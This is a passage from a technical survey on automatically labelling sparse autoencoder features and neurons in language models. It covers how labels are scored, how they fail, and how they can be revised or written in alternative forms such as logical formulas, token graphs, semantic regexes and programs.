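Output-side evidence can also help with "dead" features, which nothing in the corpus activates. In some Gemma SAEs, up to 29 percent of features are dead. For each of 1,850 such features, the researchers wrote 150 sentences based on the output-side labels and built 1,450 sequences from the tokens that VocabProj and TokenChange had found. Of the residual-stream features, 62 percent responded to at least one of these inputs, but only 9 percent of the MLP features did. In most successes, a single token after the start-of-text marker was enough. With 1,600 attempts per feature, some of these successes may be accidental,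 and a feature that responds to an isolated token might still play no part in ordinary text.

### Steering a model and asking it to describe the result

A steered model can also write the label. Paulo and colleagues mention earlier work in which researchers asked a language model what a placeholder word meant while inserting a feature's activation at that word. The researchers used the model's answer as the label, so they needed no separate explainer or special training.

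*Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues, 2026) does something similar with images. It studies models that combine a vision encoder, which turns an image into internal numbers, with a language model that can answer questions about the image. The researchers feed the encoder a blank white image, add one SAE feature's direction at every position and ask the language model what is in the image. If the feature represents intertwined branches, the model should describe branches.

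They compared this with labels written from the five images that activate each feature most, and with a combination in which the model saw those images while they amplified the feature. One of their tests generated new images from each label. The score is the chance that such an image activates the feature more than a random photograph does, so guessing gives 0.5:

| Source of the label | Gemma 3 | InternVL3 |
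|---|---|---|
| Blank image with the feature amplified | 0.675 | 0.655 |
| Example images with a heat map of the activity | 0.791 | 0.775 |
| The same images with the feature amplified | 0.838 | 0.833 |

Steering alone came last on most of the scores, but it improved with larger language models (from 4 to 12 to 27 billion parameters), and adding it to the example images helped. Because all the scores check which images or parts of images activate the feature, they may undervalue a label that correctly describes the feature's effect on the output.

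Steering also avoids labeling a feature with something that merely appears alongside what it responds to. If a feature responds to branches and most pictures of branches contain a bird, an explainer that sees those pictures may write "bird". Ferrando and colleagues examined the 300 features on which the two methods differed most in how well their labels matched the active regions. On InternVL3, steering gave 125 of these features a label about the background, while the heat maps gave them one about an animal. Because the researchers chose features with large differences, this doesn't show how common the mistake is. Hiding the inactive parts of the example images is a simpler remedy, and it reduced the number from 125 to 19.

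### The ablation score

Bills and colleagues had already proposed a score that involves the output. They replace a neuron's real activations with those that a scorer predicts from the label, and measure how much the model's predictions change. Atkinson and Feucht give the formula:

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}_x\left[\text{AvgJSD}\big(m(x, n{=}s(x))\,\|\,m(x)\big)\right]}{\mathbb{E}_x\left[\text{AvgJSD}\big(m(x, n{=}\mu)\,\|\,m(x)\big)\right]}$$

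$m(x)$ stands for the model's next-token probabilities on text $x$, $n{=}s(x)$ means neuron $n$ has the predicted activations, and $n{=}\mu$ means it has its average activation everywhere. JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are and is 0 when they are identical. The formula averages this divergence over tokens and texts.

A perfect prediction leaves the output unchanged and scores 1. The score is 0 if the predicted activations disturb the output as much as the constant average does, and negative if they disturb it more. For example, if the average causes a divergence of 0.020 and the predictions cause one of 0.015, the score is 1 − 0.015/0.020 = 0.25.

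The score penalizes activation errors by how much they change the model's output, so even a small error can lower it a lot. But it is still a score for a label that describes the neuron's input. For the neuron that is active on full stops, the label "full stops" could score 1 without mentioning capital letters or counting. The calculation also took a lot of compute, so the team mostly relied on the simulation score, which they found to be a reasonable proxy.

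### The intervention score and the need for equal strength

Paulo and colleagues' intervention score does test a description of the effect. For each feature, the subject model continues 30 prompts by up to eight tokens, once normally and once with the feature amplified. A scorer, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, reads each passage followed by the words "The above passage contains an amplified amount of", and the researchers calculate how probable it finds the label as the next words. The score is

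$$S = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathbb{E}_{i \sim G_I(x)}\log p(z \mid i) - \mathbb{E}_{g \sim G(x)}\log p(z \mid g)\Big],$$

where $z$ is the label, $x$ is a prompt, $i$ is a passage written with the intervention and $g$ is one written without it. A score of 0 means that amplifying the feature made the label no more probable on average. With natural logarithms, a score of 0.69 means that it made the label about twice as probable.

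A strong enough intervention can make almost any feature look interpretable. If a researcher amplifies a feature until the model repeats "reputation" eight times, the label is obvious, but this reveals little about what the feature does at ordinary levels. Giving every feature the same activation doesn't solve the problem, because the same number may have almost no effect for one feature and overwhelm the model for another. Paulo and colleagues therefore define strength by the change in the output:

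$$\sigma = \mathbb{E}_x\left[D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_I(\cdot \mid x)\big)\right]$$

$D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the intervention changes the next-token probabilities. For example, if an intervention raises one token's probability from 0.01 to 0.02 and lowers all the others in proportion, the divergence is about 0.003. Raising it to 0.99 instead gives a divergence of about 4.5. Paulo and colleagues adjust each feature's amplification until the divergence is within about 10 percent of a chosen target, and compare scores only at the same target. Gur-Arieh and colleagues match the strengths in their output test the same way.

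At equal strength, features of trained SAEs scored higher than random directions, and higher than the same features with their labels shuffled. Scores were also higher in later layers, probably because these are closer to the output. Since the continuations are only eight tokens long, the score can miss effects that take longer to appear.

In layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, the fuzzing and intervention scores had a slight negative correlation. On average, features whose inputs were hard to describe had effects that were somewhat easier to describe. This fits the "reputation" feature, but there was little correlation in early layers or in layer 41. A low fuzzing score is therefore not enough reason to dismiss a feature as meaningless, especially when a VocabProj label takes so little compute to produce. The result doesn't mean that a good input-side label is a bad guide to the effect, because the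 two scores are for different labels, one written from inputs and one from outputs.

### Choosing a label for the job

Someone who uses a feature to monitor inputs, for example to flag requests about a dangerous subject, needs an input-side label. The monitor is only useful if its user knows what activates the feature. Which outputs the feature promotes matters much less for this purpose.

Researchers who steer a model with a feature need a label that describes the feature's effect on the output. Amplifying a feature that is active on angry messages might make the model answer angrily or apologise, and the activating examples would look the same in either case. Researchers should base the label on tests that amplify the feature at about the strength they plan to use and on similar prompts, because results from a short prompt such as "I think" may not hold in a long technical conversation.

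Amplification is less suitable for predicting the effect of removing a feature, because it can push the activation far above its usual range. Liu and Deng used a more direct test, setting the feature to zero on text where it is naturally active.

To explain a particular answer, a researcher needs both labels, one for why the feature was active and one for what it contributed. Keeping the labels separate is better than merging them, because a reader who sees only "war in business contexts" can't tell which part describes the input and which describes the effect.

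## How labels go wrong, and how to repair them

A label can be wrong about a component's inputs in two ways. It can fit text that doesn't activate the component (a false alarm), or fail to fit text that does (a miss).

### An early audit of the best labels

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang and colleagues looked for both kinds of error in OpenAI's labels for GPT-2 XL neurons. They counted about 1,700 neurons whose labels had a simulation score of at least 0.8 and drew 300 of these at random. They read each label strictly, as a claim that the neuron is active on every string that fits the label and on no others.

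To find false alarms, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit each label and write a sentence around each one. To find misses, they searched a large corpus for tokens that activated the neuron and asked GPT-3.5 whether those tokens fit the label. They checked the sentences by hand, found more than 95 percent valid, and removed the wrong or ambiguous ones.

Misses were even more common than false alarms. Recall was 0.50, meaning that even these high-scoring labels missed half of the activity, while precision was 0.64. The F1 score, which combines the two, averaged 0.56, compared with 0 for labels paired with random neurons, so the labels did contain real information. The simulation score didn't help identify the worst labels, as its correlation with F1 was −0.1. However, all 300 labels had simulation scores between 0.8 and 1, and a correlation is hard to detect in such a narrow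 range.

In the other half of the audit, the researchers swapped activations between prompts, using tasks that GPT-2 XL solves perfectly and 256 pairs of prompts per task. On most tasks, the labels picked out the neurons that mattered about as well as chance. The neurons' actual activations were a far better guide, so the labels are partly to blame. But neurons are also a poor unit to label, because a label for one neuron can describe only a small part of a function spread over many. Even in the first layer, it took the best-matching 20 percent of neurons, more than a thousand, to produce 80 percent of the effect. The researchers found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the answer as its label predicted.

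Dictionary features have done better since then, though it is hard to say by how much. *FADE*, the evaluation framework of Puri and colleagues, includes a measure called faithfulness. The subject model continues random passages while the researchers set a component to several different strengths, and GPT-4o mini judges which continuations contain the concept in the label:

$$\text{Faithfulness} = \frac{\max(\max(R) - R_0,\ 0)}{1 - R_0}$$

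$R$ lists the share of continuations with the concept at each strength, and $R_0$ is the share with the component set to zero. If the share is 2 percent at zero and 20 percent at the most effective strength, the faithfulness is 0.18/0.98, or about 0.18. In layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, faithfulness averaged about 0.01 for neurons and about 0.17 for SAE features.

Some of this gap may come from the method. Puri and colleagues multiplied each neuron's own activation, which may be close to zero on a random passage, but they set each feature to multiples of the highest activation they had seen for it. The features were probably changed much more than the neurons. A faithfulness of 0.17 is also low in absolute terms, so the 2023 warning against using labels to decide which part of a model to edit still holds for many features.

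### Labels that cause false alarms

The simplest cause of false alarms is a label that is too broad. One feature in *FADE* responds to the idiom "under someone's belt", but its label is "belt". Text about leather belts fits the label but doesn't activate the feature. As with "the word stop", random test passages will rarely reveal the mistake, but text generated from the label will.

Labels often identify the right token but get the context wrong. Huang and colleagues found a neuron labeled "days of the week" where the label wrongly predicted activity on days that didn't follow the word "on". The neuron was also active on "Google" and "Facebook" when they followed "on". So the preposition, which the label omits, mattered at least as much as the day.

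*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) reports a similar case in Llama 3.1 8B, using SAE features that OpenAI's o4-mini had labelled. A layer 18 feature labelled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" is inactive on the word "coffee" by itself, but active on words that follow "cup of" or "drank", including "poison" in "cup of poison".

Explainers may make this mistake because the prompt emphasizes the active tokens over the words around them. Lee and colleagues tested their prompts on puzzles, made-up neurons for which the correct explanation is known. One puzzle responds to words for stopping, but only when they are negated. With OpenAI's original prompt, GPT-4's explanation was "verbs related to cessation or stopping". When the prompt gave the passage as plain text with a short list of the most active tokens, the explanation included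 the negation. Another puzzle responds only to years that are historically wrong. GPT-4's explanations left out the error with the original prompt and with brackets alone, but included it with plain text and a list. The prompt format had made no significant difference to GPT-4's average score on real neurons, but that average may hide an advantage for plain text with a list on components that depend on context.

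Abstract labels are especially open to this fault, because a surface cue often accompanies the abstract property. In *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied features that researchers had selected because they seemed related to reasoning. They inserted tokens into text to see whether the tokens alone would activate such a feature, and used a language model to search for counterexamples. The conference version, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, reports that SAEs can favour simple cues that occur alongside reasoning, and that steering changed benchmark results very little in a small study. A label such as "step-by-step reasoning" could score well on ordinary passages even if the feature responds only to phrases that introduce a step.

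### Labels that miss activity

The coffee feature in the title of Ronge and colleagues' paper is in layer 29 and is labeled "references to coffee". It is active on the letters "coff", so it also activates on "coffin". To check this, the researchers gave the model the beginning of a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral. The model normally wrote about a coffin. With the feature strongly suppressed, it wrote "casket" instead, so the word changed but the meaning stayed the same.

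"Coffee" is presumably much more common in the corpus than "coffin", so the explainer probably saw few coffins or none. Two other features show the same kind of fault:

| Label | What also activates the feature |
|---|---|
| The word "Morocco" and its variations or related concepts | "morsel", "morals" and other words with the letters "mor" |
| References to exposure to hazards or influential experiences | "exposure" in a passage about photography |

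Ronge and colleagues take the coffee and Morocco features as evidence against the claim that SAEs extract human concepts. That seems right for these two features, but a string of letters describes each one briefly and accurately, so the labels can be fixed. The researchers looked for examples instead of drawing a random sample, so their cases don't show how common the fault is. Another coffee feature, in layer 18, behaved as its label predicts in English, German and Japanese.

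Explainers can also overlook opposites. Huang and colleagues inspected 100 neuron labels with misses, and in at least six cases the neuron was also active on the opposite of what the label described. One label was "small or minor changes, issues or improvements". They wrote pairs of sentences that differed in one adjective, such as "a minor turning point" and "a major turning point", and the neuron was about as active on the large changes as on the small ones. If the explainer's examples had included both large and small changes, it would have labeled the neuron as responding to the size of a change.

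Other labels are accurate only for a feature's strongest activations. Ronge and colleagues list a feature in layer 15 labeled "references to discussions or mentions of climate change and its impacts" that is active on 96.67 percent of all tokens. Its strongest examples may well have been about climate change, but the label can't explain why the feature is active on nearly everything else. Sampling examples from the whole activation range, as Paulo and colleagues do, makes this mistake less likely. Anyone who publishes labels could also print the share of tokens on which each feature is active, which takes no extra computation.

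In most of the misses that Huang and colleagues inspected, the neuron was active on text that was unrelated to the label but formed a coherent concept of its own. This is expected of polysemantic neurons, but dictionary features can have the same problem. One feature in *FADE* activates strongly on the word "each" and on many unrelated words. A label for "each" is correct but incomplete, and the only way to find out what it leaves out is to look at activating text that doesn't contain the word.

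### Patterns that come from the corpus

A label can also fit one corpus very well and fail on the next. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, studied BERT, a Google language model that represents a sentence by 768 numbers, and treated each number as a neuron. They looked at the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221:

| Corpus | What the top sentences have in common |
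|---|---|
| Questions from the website Quora | They ask for the meaning of a song |
| Passages from Wikipedia | They begin with a date and report an event |
| Novels | Someone takes an object out of a pocket, coat or briefcase |

Anyone using only one of these corpora would have had a clear and convincing label. The researchers then examined 25 randomly chosen neurons, 33 random directions (arbitrary combinations of the 768 numbers) and 29 random sets of sentences. Two people read each set of ten sentences without knowing whether it held top examples or random sentences. Both readers found a pattern in 80 percent of the sets from neurons, 82 percent of those from random directions and 14 percent of the random sets. On average, a neuron had 2.5 different patterns across four corpora.

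The more troubling result is that a random direction in BERT looked just as meaningful as a neuron. In the image classifier that Bau and colleagues tested in 2017, random directions matched far fewer concepts than single units did. The researchers who tested BERT explain their result by the way it Places similar sentences close together and puts each corpus in its own region. The sentences furthest along any direction are then likely to be neighbours, and so to resemble each other, whether or not the model uses that direction.

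They also counted how often a word became steadily more common or steadily rarer as a neuron's activation rose. This happened for 27 percent of neuron-word pairs in the novels and 23 percent in one set of Wikipedia passages, but for only 7 percent in both. So some directions have a meaning that carries over between corpora, but most of the trends hold in only one.

Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every hypothesis on several data sets. An automated pipeline would do this by writing the label from one corpus and scoring it on another. SAE features should be less prone to the illusion than BERT's neurons because they are inactive on most text, so they have no top examples in a corpus that lacks what they respond to. But a feature with several meanings may still show a different one in each corpus.

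### Wording that fits too much

Some labels are too vague to be judged right or wrong. More than 30 percent of OpenAI's neuron labels contain the words "related to". Huang and colleagues ask whether "mentions of pizza and related food items" covers all Italian food, or pizza toppings, or both. Other labels follow a general term with a narrower one, as in "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods". It isn't clear whether this label predicts activity on a question mark. Two scorers can reasonably disagree about such labels, and a generous one will accept them for most examples. Huang and colleagues suggest that a programming language or another formal notation might work better than English.

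A label can also be clear and still fail to tell one feature from another. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, calls this descriptive collision. Many features share one explanation, which is the reverse of polysemanticity, where one feature has many meanings. Across the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B, Ronge and colleagues found over 150 features whose labels mention coffee. Three of them, in different layers, share the label "references to coffee" but respond to different words and have different effects when amplified.

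Slight differences in the labels' wording don't help much either. For each of five coffee features in layer 18, the researchers chose ten terms specific to its label, such as "WiFi" for the feature about cafés and coffee culture. The intended feature responded most in only two of the five cases. Picking a feature for steering by these labels is therefore close to guessing. A test can expose this problem only if its non-activating passages come from features with similar labels or, as in EleutherAI's neighbour test, similar directions.

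### A bad label or a feature without a clean one

When a label fails, the fault may lie with the explainer or with the feature. *FADE* separates the two with three measures besides faithfulness. For clarity, GPT-4o mini writes text that fits the label, and the researchers compare the feature's activations on it with those on random natural text. For responsiveness, it reads natural passages from high and low in the activation range and rates how clearly each one expresses the concept. The researchers drop the doubtful passages and compare the activations of the other two groups. Both measures use the formula

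$$G = \left|\,2\,P(a_c > a_n) - 1\,\right|,$$

where $P(a_c > a_n)$ is the chance that a passage with the concept has a higher activation than a passage without it. $G$ is 1 if the feature separates the two groups perfectly and 0 if it doesn't separate them at all.

Purity uses the same rated passages but concentrates on the strongest activations. The researchers rank the passages from strongest to weakest activation. For each passage that contains the concept, they calculate what share of the passages ranked up to and including it contain the concept. Purity is the average of these shares.

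Suppose that 10 of 100 passages contain the concept. Another 10 contain something unrelated that activates the feature even more strongly, and the other 80 leave it inactive. Each passage with the concept ranks above 80 of the 90 without it, so the responsiveness is 2 × 80/90 − 1, or 0.78. But the top ten passages all lack the concept, so the purity is only 0.33. A score that mostly compares active with inactive text would not reveal the second meaning.

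Low clarity with high responsiveness and purity suggests that the label is imprecise. For example, natural passages that activate the "belt" feature contain the word, but text written from the label doesn't activate it. Low purity means that the feature also activates strongly on text the label doesn't describe. Puri and colleagues read this as a sign of polysemanticity, such as when a label captures a feature's main concept but not its others.

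Low purity doesn't prove that the feature is at fault, though. If the layer 29 feature were labeled "references to coffee", every passage about coffins would lower its purity, but a label about the letters "coff" would raise it again. Puri and colleagues allow a feature to have several unrelated meanings as long as the label covers them all. It makes sense to rewrite the label first, and to conclude that the feature is the problem only if no short description covers its strong activations. The intruder test, which needs no label, can then provide a second check.

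Puri and colleagues applied the measures to 1,000 neurons and 1,000 SAE features from the same layer of Gemma 2 2B:

| | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| SAE features | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 |

The features were purer than the neurons but had lower clarity. Many had labels that were close to the right concept but not exact enough to produce text that activated the feature. This is hopeful for repair, since more of the problem lies in the labels.

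The measures give another reason not to rely on one score. Among neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the 10% with the best simulation scores had only slightly higher clarity and responsiveness than the average neuron, and lower purity.

### Revising labels with counterexamples

Scores rose when Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 revise its labels using counterexamples. For the "don't stop" neuron, one sentence where "stop" appears but the neuron stays inactive could be enough for GPT-4 to add the missing condition. The labels may have improved more than the scores did, because a broad label loses little when it is tested on top-activating and random passages.

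Counterexamples work best for correcting false alarms. A model that starts from the label "references to coffee" is unlikely to test the word "coffin", so it will probably leave a label that is too narrow unchanged. To correct misses, the explainer needs new activating text from the corpus, preferably passages that a scorer using the current label has rejected. The final score should be based on passages that were not used in the revision.

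Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) address both overly broad labels and features with several meanings in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*. They choose negative sentences that are similar to the activating ones. Their labels have a fixed structure with separate components, so a feature with two meanings doesn't need one vague phrase to cover both. Their explainer refines a label step by step, branching into a tree of alternatives. They found that the structure and the tree both improved the explanations, and that the similar negatives exposed biases in existing methods. Han and colleagues (2025) go further in *SAGE* and have an agent run the whole process.

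Some of the gains available from simpler changes are known from *FADE*. These are averages for SAE features of Gemma 2 2B, before and after each change:

| Change | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| New prompt and text preparation instead of Neuronpedia's labels | 0.43 → 0.57 | 0.67 → 0.78 | 0.60 → 0.69 |
| 20 worked examples in the prompt instead of none | 0.53 → 0.61 | 0.76 → 0.81 | 0.70 → 0.73 |
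| 50 activating examples instead of 5 | 0.56 → 0.60 | 0.77 → 0.79 | 0.67 → 0.71 |
| GPT-4o as explainer instead of GPT-4o mini | 0.58 → 0.61 | 0.78 → 0.80 | 0.70 → 0.73 |

The first row probably overstates how good the new labels are, because Puri and colleagues had used *FADE* to improve their prompt. Still, rewriting the instructions helped more than a larger explainer or ten times as many examples. With the same method, clarity fell from 0.57 for a dictionary of about 16,000 features to 0.46 for one of 65,000. Puri and colleagues suspect that larger dictionaries divide concepts more finely, which makes the exact concept harder to describe.

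## Explanations in forms other than prose

Some of the faults in labels come from ordinary language. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang and colleagues argue that people can say a lot in a few vague words because listeners work out the meaning from context or ask for clarification. A label's reader can't ask, so ambiguities remain. For example, it isn't clear whether "years between 2000 and 2003" includes 2000 and 2003, and the researchers had to decide that it does before they could test the label.

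Explainers could write in a restricted, more precise kind of English, but readers would then need training to understand it, which would remove the main advantage of using English. Huang and colleagues therefore lean towards a formal notation.

A variant of the earlier "don't stop" example shows how the alternatives differ. In it, a made-up feature has an activation of 10 on "stop" after "don't", 6 on "stop" after "won't", and 0 everywhere else. A good prose label would be "the word 'stop' after 'don't' or 'won't', more strongly after 'don't'". This label leaves out how much stronger the activation is after "don't" and whether "do not stop" counts.

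### Token tables

The simplest alternative is a table of the average activation for each token. Researchers build it by running the subject model over a corpus, then predict activations on new text by looking up each token. They can score the predictions by correlation, as in simulation scoring, but without a scorer model.

Suppose that 5 percent of the occurrences of "stop" follow "don't" and another 5 percent follow "won't". The table then gives "stop" a value of 0.05 × 10 + 0.05 × 6 = 0.8, and every other token 0. On the text it came from, no other rule that looks at one token at a time can have a higher correlation with the real activations. That correlation is

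$$r = \sqrt{\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\mathbb{E}[a \mid t])}{\operatorname{Var}(a)}},$$

where $a$ is the activation and $\mathbb{E}[a \mid t]$ is the table's value for token $t$. Here it is only about 0.31, because the table can't tell one "stop" from another.

A token table is therefore a useful baseline for prose. A label that scores no better than the table probably contains little correct information about context. According to Atkinson and Feucht, OpenAI compared GPT-4's labels for GPT-2 XL with a token table and with labels that GPT-4 wrote from the table's top entries. Scores fell in deeper layers. According to the credits of the paper by Bills and colleagues, Dan Mossing used comparisons with token baselines to find many neurons that do more than recognise a token, including neurons for similes.

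### Logical formulas

A logical formula can combine several concepts. Mu and Andreas build such formulas by beam search. They start with single concepts, join them to others with AND, OR or NOT, keep the ten formulas with the highest intersection over union (IoU), and repeat until the formulas reach a maximum length.

They tried this on a text model that decides whether a second sentence follows from a first one, contradicts it, or does neither. Their concepts recorded whether each of 2,000 common words appeared in either sentence, along with parts of speech and the overlap between the sentences. With concepts like these, the formula for the made-up feature would be:

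`stop AND (don't OR won't)`

If "stop" appears in 100 passages and the feature is active in 10 of them and nowhere else, the single concept "stop" has an IoU of 0.10. If the longer formula fits 12 passages, including those 10, its IoU is 0.83. The two false alarms might be sentences like "I won't wait at the bus stop", since the concepts don't record word order. A concept for the previous token would solve this, but someone would have to think to add it to the list.

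The same problem occurs with images. One unit's formula was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", although the unit apparently responds to vertical rails, for which the data set had no label. On average, the IoU for the image classifier rose from 0.059 with single concepts to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts. Even with the formulas, most of what either the neuron or the formula covered lay outside their overlap. Mu and Andreas compared their formulas with single concepts, not with prose.

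In the text model, the formulas revealed crude shortcuts. One neuron was active when "man" appeared in the first sentence but not the second, and it pushed the model towards answering "contradiction". The better a formula fitted a neuron, the less accurate the model tended to be when that neuron was active (a correlation of −0.60). The correlation was positive in the image classifier (0.31), so a good fit does not by itself show that a neuron is doing something sensible.

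Later work deals with several limits of the method:

- **The search.** Beam search may miss the best formula. According to *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025), trying every formula in the setting of Mu and Andreas would take 2.8 × 10¹⁴ operations.
- **The concept list.** *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) has a model mark the concepts in the images instead of people, and lets the user add concepts after seeing the first results.
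- **The activation range.** The image formulas describe only a unit's highest activations. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, divide the activations into several ranges to cover more of the unit's behaviour.
- **Strength.** A formula is either true or false. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) keeps the strength of the activation. In this form, the made-up feature would be 10 × "stop after don't" + 6 × "stop after won't".

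### Graphs of token patterns

Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Neuron to Graph*, find the context words by experiment, so they don't need a concept list. Their program works like this on the made-up feature:

1. It takes a passage that strongly activates the feature, such as "please don't stop now", and finds the most active token, "stop".
2. It adds the preceding tokens one at a time until the activation is at least half of its original value. This leaves "don't stop".
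3. It replaces each remaining context token with padding and measures how far the activation falls. Here the activation falls to 0, so "don't" matters.
4. A small language model, DistilBERT, suggests substitutes for "don't". The program keeps "won't", which gives an activation of 6, and rejects "must", which gives 0.
5. It joins the results into a graph in which "don't" and "won't" both lead to "stop", and stores the activation for each path.

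The fourth step could find "won't" even if none of the original passages contained it, whereas an explainer shown only examples would have trouble identifying a word missing from them.

Foote and colleagues built a graph for each of the roughly 18,000 neurons in a six-layer language model, taking 48 hours on one graphics processor. They compared the graphs with two lookup tables. One stored the highest activation seen for each token, and the other also required the five preceding tokens to match. They counted a neuron as active when its activation was above half of its highest value.

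| | First layer: precision / recall / F1 | Last layer: precision / recall / F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Graph | 0.67 / 0.84 / 0.68 | 0.38 / 0.68 / 0.37 |
| Token table | 0.45 / 0.89 / 0.53 | 0.20 / 0.81 / 0.27 |
| Table with five preceding tokens | 0.97 / 0.13 / 0.17 | 0.86 / 0.26 / 0.28 |

The graphs had the best F1 score in every layer, but in the last layer most of their predicted activations were wrong. Neurons in later layers tend to respond to a concept that many different words can express, and the graphs only match exact tokens. The test passages also came from each neuron's 20 strongest examples, so precision on ordinary text is probably lower. The researchers did not score the graphs against prose explanations.

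Graphs are much easier to search for a pattern than prose labels, which may describe the same pattern in different words. Foote and colleagues looked for graphs in which the same token appears both as context and as the active token, and found a neuron that responds to repeated sequences of almost any kind. They also compared graphs automatically and found 60 pairs of neurons that behave nearly the same way.

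### Semantic regular expressions

A regular expression is a pattern that a computer can match against text, character by character. Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Regexes*, extend the idea to meanings. Their language has three basic elements: a *symbol* matches an exact string, a *lexeme* matches all forms of a word, and a *field* matches anything in a category, such as colours. Users can put elements in sequence, offer alternatives, make an element optional or require a topic. The made-up feature becomes:

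`([:symbol don't:]|[:symbol won't:]) [:symbol stop:]`

This specifies the order of the words, but it doesn't show that only "stop" is active, or how strongly. The language also doesn't specify whether a capitalized "Stop" counts.

To produce the expressions, GPT-4o mini reads ten activating examples, a short definition of the language and four worked examples. A scorer then applies the usual tests, since a computer can't match a field like "colours" without a model. The table compares the results with prose labels that the same explainer wrote from 20 examples:

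| | GPT-2 small, prose / regex | Gemma 2 2B, 16,000 features, prose / regex | Gemma 2 2B, 65,000 features, prose / regex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.70 / 0.68 | 0.59 / 0.57 | 0.45 / 0.47 |
| Detection | 0.86 / 0.81 | 0.86 / 0.79 | 0.85 / 0.79 |
| Fuzzing | 0.88 / 0.83 | 0.86 / 0.77 | 0.85 / 0.79 |
| Responsiveness | 0.87 / 0.83 | 0.82 / 0.76 | 0.79 / 0.76 |
| Purity | 0.78 / 0.66 | 0.77 / 0.58 | 0.75 / 0.59 |
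| Faithfulness | 0.52 / 0.37 | 0.49 / 0.38 | 0.40 / 0.28 |

Boggust and colleagues conclude that semantic regexes are as accurate as prose. Their results support this for clarity, which measures whether text written from the description activates the feature, but prose scores better on average on every other measure. Some of the gap may be because the scorer had only a brief description of the semantic regex language and sometimes misread it. Using GPT-4o as both explainer and scorer didn't close the gap on GPT-2 features.

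The regexes are shorter, with a median of 41 characters compared with 139 for prose. They are also more consistent. When the explainer was given different samples of a feature's examples, it wrote the same regex 34 percent of the time, but never the same prose label. (An older prompt based on OpenAI's method gave identical prose labels 12 percent of the time.) The consistency makes duplicate features easier to find, though features with identical regexes could still behave differently.

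### A test with human readers

Boggust and colleagues also tested whether people understand the regexes. Each of 24 AI experts from one company saw three features described in prose and three described by regexes. For each feature, they wrote three phrases that should activate it and one near miss that should not. The score was the highest activation on the three phrases minus the activation on the near miss.

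Readers did as well or better with the regex on 9 of the 12 features. Extra details in the prose sometimes misled them. For example, the prose label for a feature that responds to the phrase "expected to" mentioned anticipation of future events, so one person wrongly thought that the phrase wouldn't activate the feature in a sentence about what the phrase means. Readers did much better with prose on two features. One of these responded to days of the week in full sentences, but the regex led many people to write just "Monday", which activated it only slightly.

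The study gives modest support for regexes. Only about six people saw each feature in each format. If the formats were equally good, a result of at least 9 out of 12 would occur about 7 percent of the time. The researchers also chose features for which both descriptions were accurate, so the test measures how well people understand accurate descriptions, not how often descriptions are accurate.

### Programs

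A short program can describe the made-up feature exactly:

```python
def activation(tokens, i):
    if i > 0 and tokens[i] == "stop":
        if tokens[i - 1] == "don't":
            return 10
        if tokens[i - 1] == "won't":
            return 6
    return 0
```

An explainer or a person could write the program, and researchers could score it by running it on text and comparing its output with the real activations. This makes near misses easy to find. If "stop" occurs once in 10,000 tokens, 10 million tokens contain about 1,000 examples, and checking the program against all of them takes almost no compute once researchers have recorded the activations. If the program didn't check the preceding word, its false alarms would be obvious.

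Huang and colleagues used a simple pattern-matching program to check labels about spelling, because GPT-3.5 has no direct access to the letters inside a token. They did not compare programs with prose as explanations.

Programs work best for spelling, position, counting and exact phrases, but are poor at describing sarcasm or references to food. Adding a long word list would probably still miss cases, and having the program call a language model would reintroduce the scorer's errors. A program can also become so long that it memorises its examples, so researchers should limit its length and test it on new text.

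### Several descriptions for one component

None of these forms makes a polysemantic component simple. If the made-up feature were also active on Dutch recipes, the obvious solution would be to describe each meaning separately. PRISM, a 2025 framework, is designed to describe several concepts in one feature, and Boggust and colleagues mention that it could be used with their language.

One way to produce a set of descriptions is to group the activating passages by similarity and label each group. Researchers can then test each description separately and check how much of the total activity the set covers. If 60 percent of the active tokens are "stop" and the rest are in recipes, a perfect label for "stop" alone has a recall of 0.6, and adding a perfect label for the recipes raises it to 1. Adding a description never lowers recall, so each added description also needs a test for false alarms.

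Some of the other forms can also separate meanings. One neuron graph that Foote and colleagues examined had three unconnected parts, one each for phrases in Dutch, English and Swedish. A semantic regex can list alternatives, but for a feature with many meanings it becomes an unreadable string of unrelated symbols. Such a list may be accurate without explaining why the model groups these meanings together.

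### Choosing a form

The best form depends on what the user wants to do with it:

- **Exact prediction.** Use a token table if the component responds to a token regardless of context, and a program or graph if it depends on a few nearby words. For abstract concepts, use prose with a capable scorer.
- **Search.** Use graphs to find particular words in particular contexts, and semantic regexes to find categories or likely duplicates. Prose is better for searching by a loosely defined topic.
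- **Human reading.** Use prose for unfamiliar or abstract features, and a semantic regex when the exact wording matters. Add a few activating examples and a near miss in either case.
- **Automated checking.** Use a program wherever the pattern can be written as one, because the check then doesn't depend on how a language model reads the explanation.

Someone who needs both a readable explanation and an exact test should keep a prose label alongside a program or graph. If the two predict different activations for a passage and the real activation matches the program or graph, they should correct the label.

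## Training models to explain components

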